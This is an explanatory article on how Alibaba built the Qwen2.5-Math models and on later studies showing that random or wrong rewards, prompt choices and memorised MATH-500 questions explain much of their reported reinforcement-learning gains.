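# Qwen2.5-Math and the studies of spurious rewards and benchmark contamination

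## How Alibaba built the Qwen2.5-Math models

Qwen2.5-Math is a family of language models that solve mathematics problems. The Chinese company Alibaba released it in September 2024 with open weights, so anyone can download the models, run them and train them further. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained one of the models further with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model writes answers and the ones that earn high rewards become more likely. Its test scores rose nearly as much when the rewards were random as when they went to correct answers. Most of the explanations researchers have since proposed involve what the model had already learned from Alibaba's training text, including test questions that the text may have contained and habits such as writing Python in the middle of a solution.

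Alibaba's Qwen team released its first math models, Qwen2-Math, in August 2024. They had 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and mainly supported English. Qwen2.5-Math followed a month later in the same sizes and added support for Chinese. The older models could only reason step by step in prose, which researchers call chain-of-thought, while the newer ones can also write Python code, run it in an interpreter and continue from the output.

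Each size comes in two versions. The base model has only been through pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, while the Instruct model has been trained further to answer requests. Besides these six models, Qwen released Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which only scores solutions.

### The training text

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the pipeline in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. To build Qwen2-Math, they took Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2 models and continued pre-training them on a mathematical collection of 700 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). To assemble the collection, they trained a small classifier to pick mathematical pages out of web archives such as Common Crawl, used the addresses of those pages to find more, and removed near-duplicates. They then used a small Qwen model to grade the remaining text for quality.

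Part of the collection came from another model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues gave it the mathematical text they had already gathered and used it to extract and polish the questions and answers in that text and to write new ones.

For Qwen2.5-Math, the collection grew to over 1 trillion tokens. The team generated more synthetic text with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, the best model of the previous series, and added web documents, books and code repositories, with an emphasis on Chinese. They also switched to the newer Qwen2.5 general models as the starting point because these were better at generating code. Yang and colleagues do not say what share of the tokens is synthetic. Alibaba released the weights but not the training text, so outsiders have to infer its contents from how the models behave.

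The term "base model" is slightly misleading for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model was not tuned before release, but its training data included many questions with worked answers, some written by a model that had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning and the outcome reward model

Yang and colleagues began turning the base models into Instruct models by training them on good solutions. They gathered 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems. Some came from the training portions of public collections, including GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and others were model-generated variations of these.

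The models also generated the solutions, through rejection sampling. The best model available wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept the correct ones that a reward model scored highest. Where the right answer wasn't known, the team treated the answer that won a weighted majority vote among the solutions as correct. The improved model then wrote the next round of solutions. This process produced 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese solutions. The team built a separate set for problems solved with Python.

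The reward model in that loop is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that emits a single number. For the Qwen2.5 version, Yang and colleagues used 618,000 problems with six sampled solutions each. A solution counted as positive if its final answer was right and negative if it was wrong, and problems where all six came out the same way were dropped from the set. Training then pushed the score of each positive solution above the score of each negative one. If $k$ of the six are right, there are $k(6-k)$ such pairs, and the loss is

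$$L = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_{pos}) - r(x,y_{neg})\right)\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of solution $y$ to problem $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues write that they wanted more detailed feedback on intermediate steps than checking the final answer can give. But the labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still counts as good. Researchers call a scorer trained on such labels an outcome reward model.

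### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 66,000 problems of moderate difficulty. Fine-tuned models of several sizes wrote eight solutions to each candidate problem, and Yang and colleagues kept the problem if two to five of the eight were right. They reasoned that the model can't learn from a problem with fewer correct solutions and has little left to learn from one with more.

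A program then checked each new answer against the known one. Training on such a check alone, without a reward model, is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A response gets a fixed reward if the program verifies it and zero otherwise. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI that appeared two months after Qwen2.5-Math.

Alibaba's own recipe was a hybrid. With $r_v$ for the program's verdict (1 or 0) and $r_m$ for the reward model's score, the total reward was

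$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

A right answer therefore always gets a reward between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets one between −1 and 0. The reward model can only affect how answers rank within each of these two groups.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older standard method, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, and then asks whether an answer did better or worse than that. GRPO does away with the second model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

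$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If one answer in a group of four is right and three are wrong, plain RLVR gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training makes all the tokens of the right answer more likely, including any that contributed nothing, and all the tokens of the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers were right, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

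Under Alibaba's hybrid reward, wrong answers can receive different advantages. Suppose the reward model scores the right answer 1 and three wrong ones 1, 0 and −2. The hybrid rewards are then 0.62, −0.38, −0.50 and −0.73, and the advantages are 1.68, −0.25, −0.49 and −0.94. Training therefore discourages the wrong answer with the highest reward-model score least.

GRPO feeds these advantages into an objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

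$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{m_{i,t}}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes:

$$m_{i,t}=\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)-\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The two sums average over the answers in the group and over the $|o_i|$ tokens of each answer. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the current model gives a token, divided by the probability under the slightly older model that wrote the answer. Multiplying this ratio by the advantage moves probability towards good answers. The term with $\beta$ penalizes the model for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Alibaba set $\beta$ to 0.001, lower than the 0.04 DeepSeek had used.

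The clip limits how much one round of training can gain by changing a token's probability. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it, a positive advantage stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.60, and a negative one stops lowering it at 0.40. The clip has no effect until the model has moved away from the version that wrote the answers. Alibaba's 7B model could do so within a round, because each round supplied 4,096 answers in batches of 512, enough for eight updates. *Spurious Rewards* argues that the clip can bias training even when the rewards carry no information.

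### The benchmarks and the scores

MATH, the most important test here, is a public set of 12,500 competition problems, split into a training part and a test part. Most of the later studies use MATH-500, which consists of 500 problems from the test part. They also use two much smaller sets from American school competitions. AMC 23 has 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and AIME 24 has 30 from the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Because the sets differ so much in size, solving one more problem raises a score by 0.2 percentage points on MATH-500 but by 3.3 on AIME 24.

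On MATH, Yang and colleagues reported 55.4% for the 7B base model and listed 53.8% for Llama-3.1-405B, a general model from Meta with more than fifty times as many parameters. Both models had four worked examples in the prompt. Such examples especially help a base model, which has not been trained to respond to questions with answers, by showing it what kind of response is wanted.

The 72B Instruct model scored 85.9% without examples in the prompt, compared with 81.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On AIME 24, it solved 9 of the 30 problems, or 12 with Python. Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA soon reported in *AceMath* that their own 7B model averaged 67.2% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 62.9%.

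### The filter for test questions

A score on a public test is hard to interpret if the test questions were in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by stripping out irrelevant punctuation and symbols, then checking each training sample against the test items. A sample counted as contaminated if it shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words) with a test item and the ratio of their longest common subsequence was above 0.6. The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Yang and colleagues do not specify which length they divide it by to get the ratio.

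The Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report describes the second condition as a way to reduce false negatives, meaning contaminated samples that the filter misses. As worded, it should do the opposite, because the filter removes a sample only if it meets both conditions. The second condition can therefore only keep text that the 13-gram match alone would have removed.

Yang and colleagues say that they filtered the pre-training text against "datasets such as GSM8K and MATH". They give a full list of twelve test sets, including AIME 24 and AMC 23, only for the later stages (fine-tuning, the reward model and reinforcement learning). It is therefore unclear whether anyone checked the trillion tokens of pre-training text for AIME or AMC problems.

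The team noticed that MATH's training set contains near-duplicates of its test questions. One training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, and a test problem divides the same sum by 9. In another pair, Krista doubles the amount she saves each day until her savings pass two dollars in the training version and five in the test version. Yang and colleagues excluded such samples. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats their table of examples as an acknowledgement of possible contamination, but that is a questionable reading because the table lists samples they removed.

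The rule compares wording, so it could miss a test question that a model had rephrased or someone had translated into Chinese, and the corpus had plenty of rewritten and Chinese material. Some test material evidently did remain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of work on flawed rewards, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed more than half of the MATH-500 questions from their opening portions.

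### The process reward models

In January 2025 Alibaba added two more scoring models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. These process reward models score each step of a solution, while the outcome reward model gives one score to the whole. Labels for the steps are hard to get because a program that can check a final answer can't easily check whether an intermediate step is sound, and experts who can are expensive.

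In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) first used a common shortcut to label solution steps as correct or incorrect. They took about 500,000 problems with known answers, had Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each, and split the solutions into steps. A model then wrote eight independent continuations from each step. The team labeled a step correct if at least one continuation reached the right final answer. Otherwise, they labeled it an error and discarded everything after it.

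These labels turned out to be noisy because the procedure measures whether a model can still reach the right answer after a given step, not whether the step is correct. A capable model may recover from a bad step or make a second mistake that cancels the first, and a weak model may fail after a correct step.

The same team had already built a benchmark, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), to measure how well a model finds errors. They collected 3,400 model-written solutions and had people with doctoral-level mathematics mark the earliest wrong step in each, if there was one. They discarded a solution if no three out of five annotators agreed, which happened about 30% of the time.

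One of the solutions concerns an angle *n* between 0 and 180 degrees with the same cosine as 568 degrees. The first two steps correctly reduce 568 to 208. The third step wrongly equates the cosine of an angle with the cosine of 180 degrees minus that angle, which has the opposite sign. A model taking the test has to identify that step. The model's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a model that approves every solution scores poorly. One scorer passed 95% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but caught only 4% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

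The annotations also show that some solutions reach a correct final answer despite a faulty step. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% had a faulty step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Any training signal based only on final answers, including RLVR, rewards those solutions in full.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels. They scored the resulting 7B models on ProcessBench and on the usual best-of-8 test, which measures how often a reward model picks a solution with the right answer from eight samples.

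| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a scorer can do worse on it by giving low scores to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, though, and a plain majority vote among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all three.

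To address this, Zhang and colleagues combined the two automated sources of labels. A general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged every solution step by step, and they kept a solution only if the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained, yet a model trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

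The finished models, which used the same filter, scored 73.5 (7B) and 78.3 (72B) on ProcessBench. GPT-4o, prompted to act as a critic, scored 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Alibaba's older outcome reward model scored only 38.9, but its best-of-8 result of 68.9% nearly matched the new 72B model's 69.3%. The new model's much better error detection therefore barely improved its choice of answers.

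These results warrant some caution because the same team built the models and ProcessBench, and Qwen models wrote roughly two thirds of the benchmark's solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), an outside study, offers some support. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall ProcessBench result in its comparison, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH portion. Good step labels also remain scarce, which *R-PRM* (2025) describes as an unsolved challenge even after Alibaba's filtering.

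For the spurious-reward experiments, Shao and colleagues trained the 7B base model, which had none of Alibaba's fine-tuning. They rewarded answers for their format, for matching a label known to be wrong, or at random. These rewards were much cruder than those from the process reward models, which the experiments did not use.

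## Training experiments with random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues used the same training recipe in every run and changed only the rule for rewarding answers. They ran GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of math questions with known answers. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 questions, and the team used those 1,024 answers for eight updates. They left out the penalty for drifting from a reference model and trained for 300 steps.

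Each response receives a reward of 1 or 0 under one of five rules. The ground-truth reward gives 1 to correct answers, as in ordinary RLVR. The majority-vote reward gives 1 for matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts at the question, even if that answer is wrong. The incorrect-label reward uses only the questions where that most common answer is wrong, and gives 1 only for matching it. The format reward gives 1 to any response with something inside `\boxed{}`, the typesetting command that Qwen's default prompt requests for the final answer. The random reward is a coin flip, regardless of the response.

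Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before the experiments. Training with ground-truth rewards added 29.1 percentage points, majority voting 27.1, incorrect labels 24.1, random rewards 21.4 and the format reward 13.8. Random rewards therefore produced about 74% of the gain from ground-truth rewards, but they worked more slowly. The model trained on them had reached 65.0% at step 150, halfway through training.

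The probability of a random reward had little effect on the model's final score. When Shao and colleagues lowered it from 50% to 0.1%, the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points, even though only about one answer per round was rewarded. When they set it to zero, the score did not change, because every advantage was zero.

Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping as the reason random rewards help, since clipping can favor whatever the model already tends to do. Having mostly right answers to reward should not be enough to explain the gains. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so when rewards are random, most of the penalized answers are right too, and the effects of the rewards and penalties should cancel.

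"Spurious Rewards" suggests two possible reasons why training on incorrect labels can help. Many wrong labels are close to the true answer, so the reward may reinforce largely sound reasoning. And a response can match a label only if the grading program can read its answer, so the reward may partly work like the format reward.

### Newer questions and other models

Results were similar on the 2024 AIME exam. Training with the ground-truth reward added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. Scores were averaged over eight attempts, and ten points corresponds to three problems.

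The results were different on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suspect that spurious rewards mostly draw out what a model already knows, and that these questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pre-training. The same pattern would appear if the models had memorized questions from the earlier tests.

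The team then repeated the experiment on eight other models. On Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, every reward except the random one clearly helped. The spurious rewards nearly always failed on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo2 improved substantially only with ground truth. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward, including ground truth.

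Two published training methods similarly worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on other models. One-example training uses a single question with its correct answer, and it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points. Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and rewards responses that match the model's current majority vote.

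Some of those failures may come from the settings. Shao and colleagues used the same single example for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models may need different ones. They also left out one term of the original training objective. Their version brought Qwen2.5-7B to 54.8%, while the inventors' released model scores 71.2%. For test-time training, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings with little tuning for the new models.

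### Python without an interpreter

To find out why Qwen models respond so differently, Shao and colleagues looked at how the models write their solutions. Before any training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on MATH-500 contained Python code, even though the model could not run it. The model wrote the program and then predicted its output, which the team calls code reasoning.

One problem asks for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and then simplified the exact answer to 3√13. Both values are correct. The model also used code when asked to convert 999 to base six, and again when Shao and colleagues changed the number. When they reworded the problem as a story about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, it switched to prose. They infer that the pre-training data contained many code-assisted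 solutions and that familiar wording triggers the use of code.

Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time. The June 2025 version of the paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% as the accuracy of responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score. At that rate, the 325 responses with code and the 175 without it give about 198 + 49 = 247 correct answers out of 500, or 49.4%.

With most of the rewards, the share of responses containing code rose to around 90% in the first 15 steps of training. With random rewards, it rose more gradually, to 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards, it also rose at first, but later fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose.

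To see where the gains came from, the team sorted the test problems by whether the model used code before and after training. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement came from problems where it switched from prose to code, and 21.4% came from problems it solved in prose both times. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, 93.9% of the improvement came from problems where it switched from code to prose. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of responses, but was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without.

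Sorting problems this way shows where the gain occurred but can't establish that code caused it. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and responses with code often avoid this, so some responses that switched to code may also have stopped repeating themselves. Shao and colleagues tried rewarding any response that didn't repeat a string more than ten times. This also raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models they tested, but did little or nothing for the other models.

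They also tried to change the amount of code directly. Forcing each response to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, and raised the 1.5B version's by 24.2 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%, as expected of models that are bad at code reasoning. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" improved the Qwen2.5-Math models by at least as much as the prompt did.

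The opposite test, which rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and contained no Python, gave mixed results. The format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which suggests that its earlier gain depended on code. But the incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500 and still produced gains, though smaller ones, on AMC and AIME. The ground-truth reward also still helped. The June 2025 version reports no such run for the random reward, where the explanation matters most.

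So code reasoning is probably one of several ways to reach a higher score. This is consistent with the paper's February 2026 revision, in which Shao and colleagues lead with the clipping explanation and present code reasoning as a case study of the habits that clipping can amplify.

### The starting score

All of these gains are measured from the untrained model's score of 49.4%. If that model could score much higher with a better test set-up, some of the improvement only makes up for the poor set-up.

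Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection in a 2025 essay about seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on one-example training, and three that reward a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with Alibaba's official figures or a standardized outside evaluation, and found that most of the papers had reported much lower scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one could under better settings. The likely causes included a poor prompt, the wrong sampling temperature, a short limit on response length, or a program that failed to find the answer in the text.

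For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the outside figure was 64.3%. (Alibaba's 55.4%, which looks closer to 49.4%, is for the full MATH test set.)

One reader pointed out a gap in the essay's comparison. Better settings might add 15 points to every score, both before and after training, and the gain from training would then be the same. Ruling this out would require testing the trained models under the better settings too. The researchers who wrote the essay agreed that this would be preferable, but knew of no released weights to test. They restated their main point by asking whether the training is improving reasoning if new settings alone can raise the score.

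Experiments by Shao and colleagues help close the gap. They tested the untrained model with five prompts and recorded the share of responses from which their program could read an answer. The last column below is the score divided by that share, assuming that unreadable responses count as wrong.

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Readable responses | Correct among readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default: reason step by step and box the answer | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
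| Only the label "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| The default instruction, moved to after the question | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Longer instructions with exact wording for the answer | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Moving the default instruction from the system message, which comes before the question, to just after the question adds 13.8 points. That matches the format reward's gain at the end of training, although the model trained on that reward had scored higher, 71.4%, at step 150. A passage of meaningless placeholder Latin adds 19.4 points. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, announced the Latin result and also notes that papers can report different baselines just because they use different prompts.

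Unreadable answers explain only part of this gain. If every response under the default prompt were readable, and as accurate as the ones that already are, the score would be about 63%. The score with the filler text is higher because a larger share of the readable answers are right. The result also weakens the code-reasoning explanation, since the sentence about Python helped less than the Latin filler did. But Shao and colleagues found that randomly picked filler texts don't always help.

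They also trained the model with each prompt. The runs with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" label and the moved instruction started up to 14 points apart but ended at similar scores. Better prompts therefore give the model some of the improvement it would otherwise get from training, rather than raising its scores by the same amount before and after training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, raised the score of untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns of a dialogue. A base model has not been tuned on dialogues in that format, so the template can hurt its performance. The model scored 50.6% with the template, close to Shao and colleagues' figure. Without it, the model scored 72.2% when it always chose the most likely next token, and 68.5% averaged over 16 random samples. Wu and colleagues repeated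 the spurious-reward training and concluded that the gains "merely converge" to the score without the template.

The next table subtracts three possible starting scores from the results of the original experiment.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 (default prompt) | Gain over 68.8 (filler text) | Gain over 72.2 (no template) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5 | +29.1 | +9.7 | +6.3 |
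| Majority vote | 76.5 | +27.1 | +7.7 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect label | 73.5 | +24.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +21.4 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | +13.8 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

On a 500-question test, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the corrected gain from random rewards is indistinguishable from zero. The gain from ground-truth rewards shrinks by two thirds or more but is probably still real.

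This subtraction is rough. The last column combines results from two laboratories, and both higher baselines are the best of several settings tried on the same test, which inflates the untrained model's score. The trained models might also do better without the template, but there is some reason to doubt they would improve much. Wu and colleagues found that the template hardly matters for a model that has learned to use it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without.

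The template may also help explain why the model families behaved differently. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.6 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B by 27.6, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by only 4.8 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's by 1.4. The two models with the largest drops are the ones that gained from spurious rewards, while the other two had lost little that training could recover. Wu and colleagues did not test OLMo2, so it's unclear whether the pattern extends to that family.

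On AIME, dropping the template reproduces less of the gain from random rewards. It raised the untrained model's average score over 16 attempts by 6.9 points on the 2024 exam and 3.3 on the 2025 exam. The 2024 increase is about two thirds of the 10.2 points that random rewards added, and the remaining gain is equivalent to about one problem out of 30.

### Where the answer appears

A more recent study, *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), helps explain the low starting score by examining how much of a reported gain arises because trained models put their answers in the format the scoring program accepts. For example, if the right answer is B, a base model might end with "The correct answer is B" and the trained model with B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the first wrong and the second right. Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that reads either form. On multiple-choice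 questions outside mathematics, 82% of the gain disappeared across four pairs of base and trained models, two of which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

On MATH-500, though, this effect was close to zero. When the program could find a stated answer, both the base and the trained models had put it in a box 96% to 97% of the time. Correct answers outside the box are therefore unlikely to explain the low starting score in the spurious-reward experiments. More likely, the default prompt and template led the model to give more wrong answers or responses with no final answer. However, Lyu's trained models had learned from correct rewards, so this is only indirect evidence about training with spurious rewards.

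### After the correction

Shao and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training with random rewards, and the model's score rose by 21.4 points, so the training did change the model. But the untrained model can reach about the same score with a good prompt, so the claim that random rewards teach nearly as much mathematics as correct ones does not hold up against this better baseline. The effect of the prompt still doesn't explain how random rewards raised the score.

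When researchers test a new training method on Qwen, a 20-point gain starting from the default prompt is not evidence that the new reward carries information, because a random reward produces an equally large gain. In their summary for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on several model families and using spurious rewards as a control.

Even the higher baseline of 72.2% may overstate what the untrained model can do. Wu and colleagues argue that this score partly reflects memory of the test questions.

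## Tests for memorised benchmark questions

A model that has memorised a test question should be able to finish it after seeing only the beginning. To test for this, Wu and colleagues cut each question after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text, gave the model the opening without a chat template, and had it write the most likely continuation. They then counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly.

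One MATH-500 problem is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect *n*th power. The first 40% of its text is "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only this, Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem word for word and solved it correctly, giving 7. Nothing in the opening hints at $2^{24}$, so the model had almost certainly seen the problem before. Llama3.1-8B continued the same opening with a different question, about divisors, and added five answer choices.

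The table shows how many questions three base models completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Test set | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

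AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench came out after all three models. The zeros on these two benchmarks suggest that the Qwen models aren't just good at guessing how competition problems end.

A model can sometimes guess the rest of a question when it is given most of the text. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the questions and Llama3.1-8B completed 10.0%, although neither could have seen them in training. Shorter openings are therefore better evidence of memorisation. Given the first 40% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 39.2% of the questions, while Llama3.1-8B completed 0.6%.

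Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer to the original question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 72.2% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text, 53.6% when given the first 60% of it, and 41.2% when given the first 40%. On AIME 2024, it answered four of the 30 questions correctly both with the first 40% of the text and with all of it.

Llama3.1-8B got only 2.4% of the MATH-500 questions right when given the first 60% of each question, but it got only 1.6% right when given the full text, so the comparison isn't informative. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a fairer comparison, because it got 43.6% right from the full text and 15.0% from the first 60%.

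Alibaba's newer Qwen3 base models gave similar results. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the questions in MATH-500 and none in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The instruction-tuned version of the same model completed only 7.4% of those in MATH-500. Tuning doesn't change what was in the pre-training text, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions.

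### A second audit

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a position paper on how researchers measure progress. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 41.2% of MATH-500 questions, 13 points lower than in the original audit. It completed 30.0% of AIME 2024 questions, more than in the original audit, and again none from AIME 2025. The exact rates evidently depend on details of the procedure, but the contrast between the older benchmarks and AIME 2025 appeared both times.

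They also tried SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions outside mathematics. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 0.7% of them and the Llama model 2.1%, so the Qwen model has no general advantage at completing questions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that math problems may be easier to complete because their wording is more formulaic. The zeros on AIME 2025 are better evidence against that explanation, since those questions follow the same conventions as the older ones.

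Together, the audits are strong evidence that many MATH-500 questions got past Alibaba's filter, but they don't show how many. Tu and colleagues point out that the test can miss a question that appeared in the training data in different words.

Tu and colleagues were also concerned that papers often compare scores measured in different ways, for example by giving the trained model more attempts than the untrained one. They retested published models with the same prompts, the same answer checker and 32 attempts per question. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 67.7% on MATH, close to the 68.5% that Wu and colleagues had measured without the chat template. This supports the view that the 49.4% starting score in the spurious-reward experiments was too low.

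In 14 comparisons of reported and retested scores, the reported score was higher in eight and lower in six. The largest drop on retesting was from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME 2024, for the small model Open-RS3-1.5B. None of the 14 comparisons involved a model trained with spurious rewards, so they don't directly test the gains reported from that training.

### Training on new arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues considered two reasons why spurious rewards might help Qwen. The model might be recalling test questions, or it might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helps. They argued that if its ability were the reason, spurious rewards should also work on questions it had never seen.

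To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, and called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It joins two of these with a randomly chosen operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division) to make a one-step problem, and combines shorter expressions in the same way to make longer ones, up to 20 steps. There are 1,000 problems of each length. One five-step problem is

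$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model will rarely get every digit of such a number right, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would give it almost nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. If the model answers $a$ and the correct answer is $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

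where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first penalty depends on the size of the error and the second on its size relative to the correct answer. For the problem above, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8000 still earns 0.47.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, with 700 of each used for training and 300 for testing. With the correct reward, the model's average reward on the test problems rose steadily. It eventually passed the model's score from before this training, counting only the best of 16 attempts at each problem.

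Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding the model's most common wrong answer did no better. Wu and colleagues saw small, unsteady gains with these rewards on the five-step problems, which they attributed to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on the ten-step problems.

An inverted reward, which is high when the correct reward is low, quickly ruined the model's performance. This is little evidence for or against contamination, because a reward that favors answers far from the truth should harm a model whether or not it has memorized anything.

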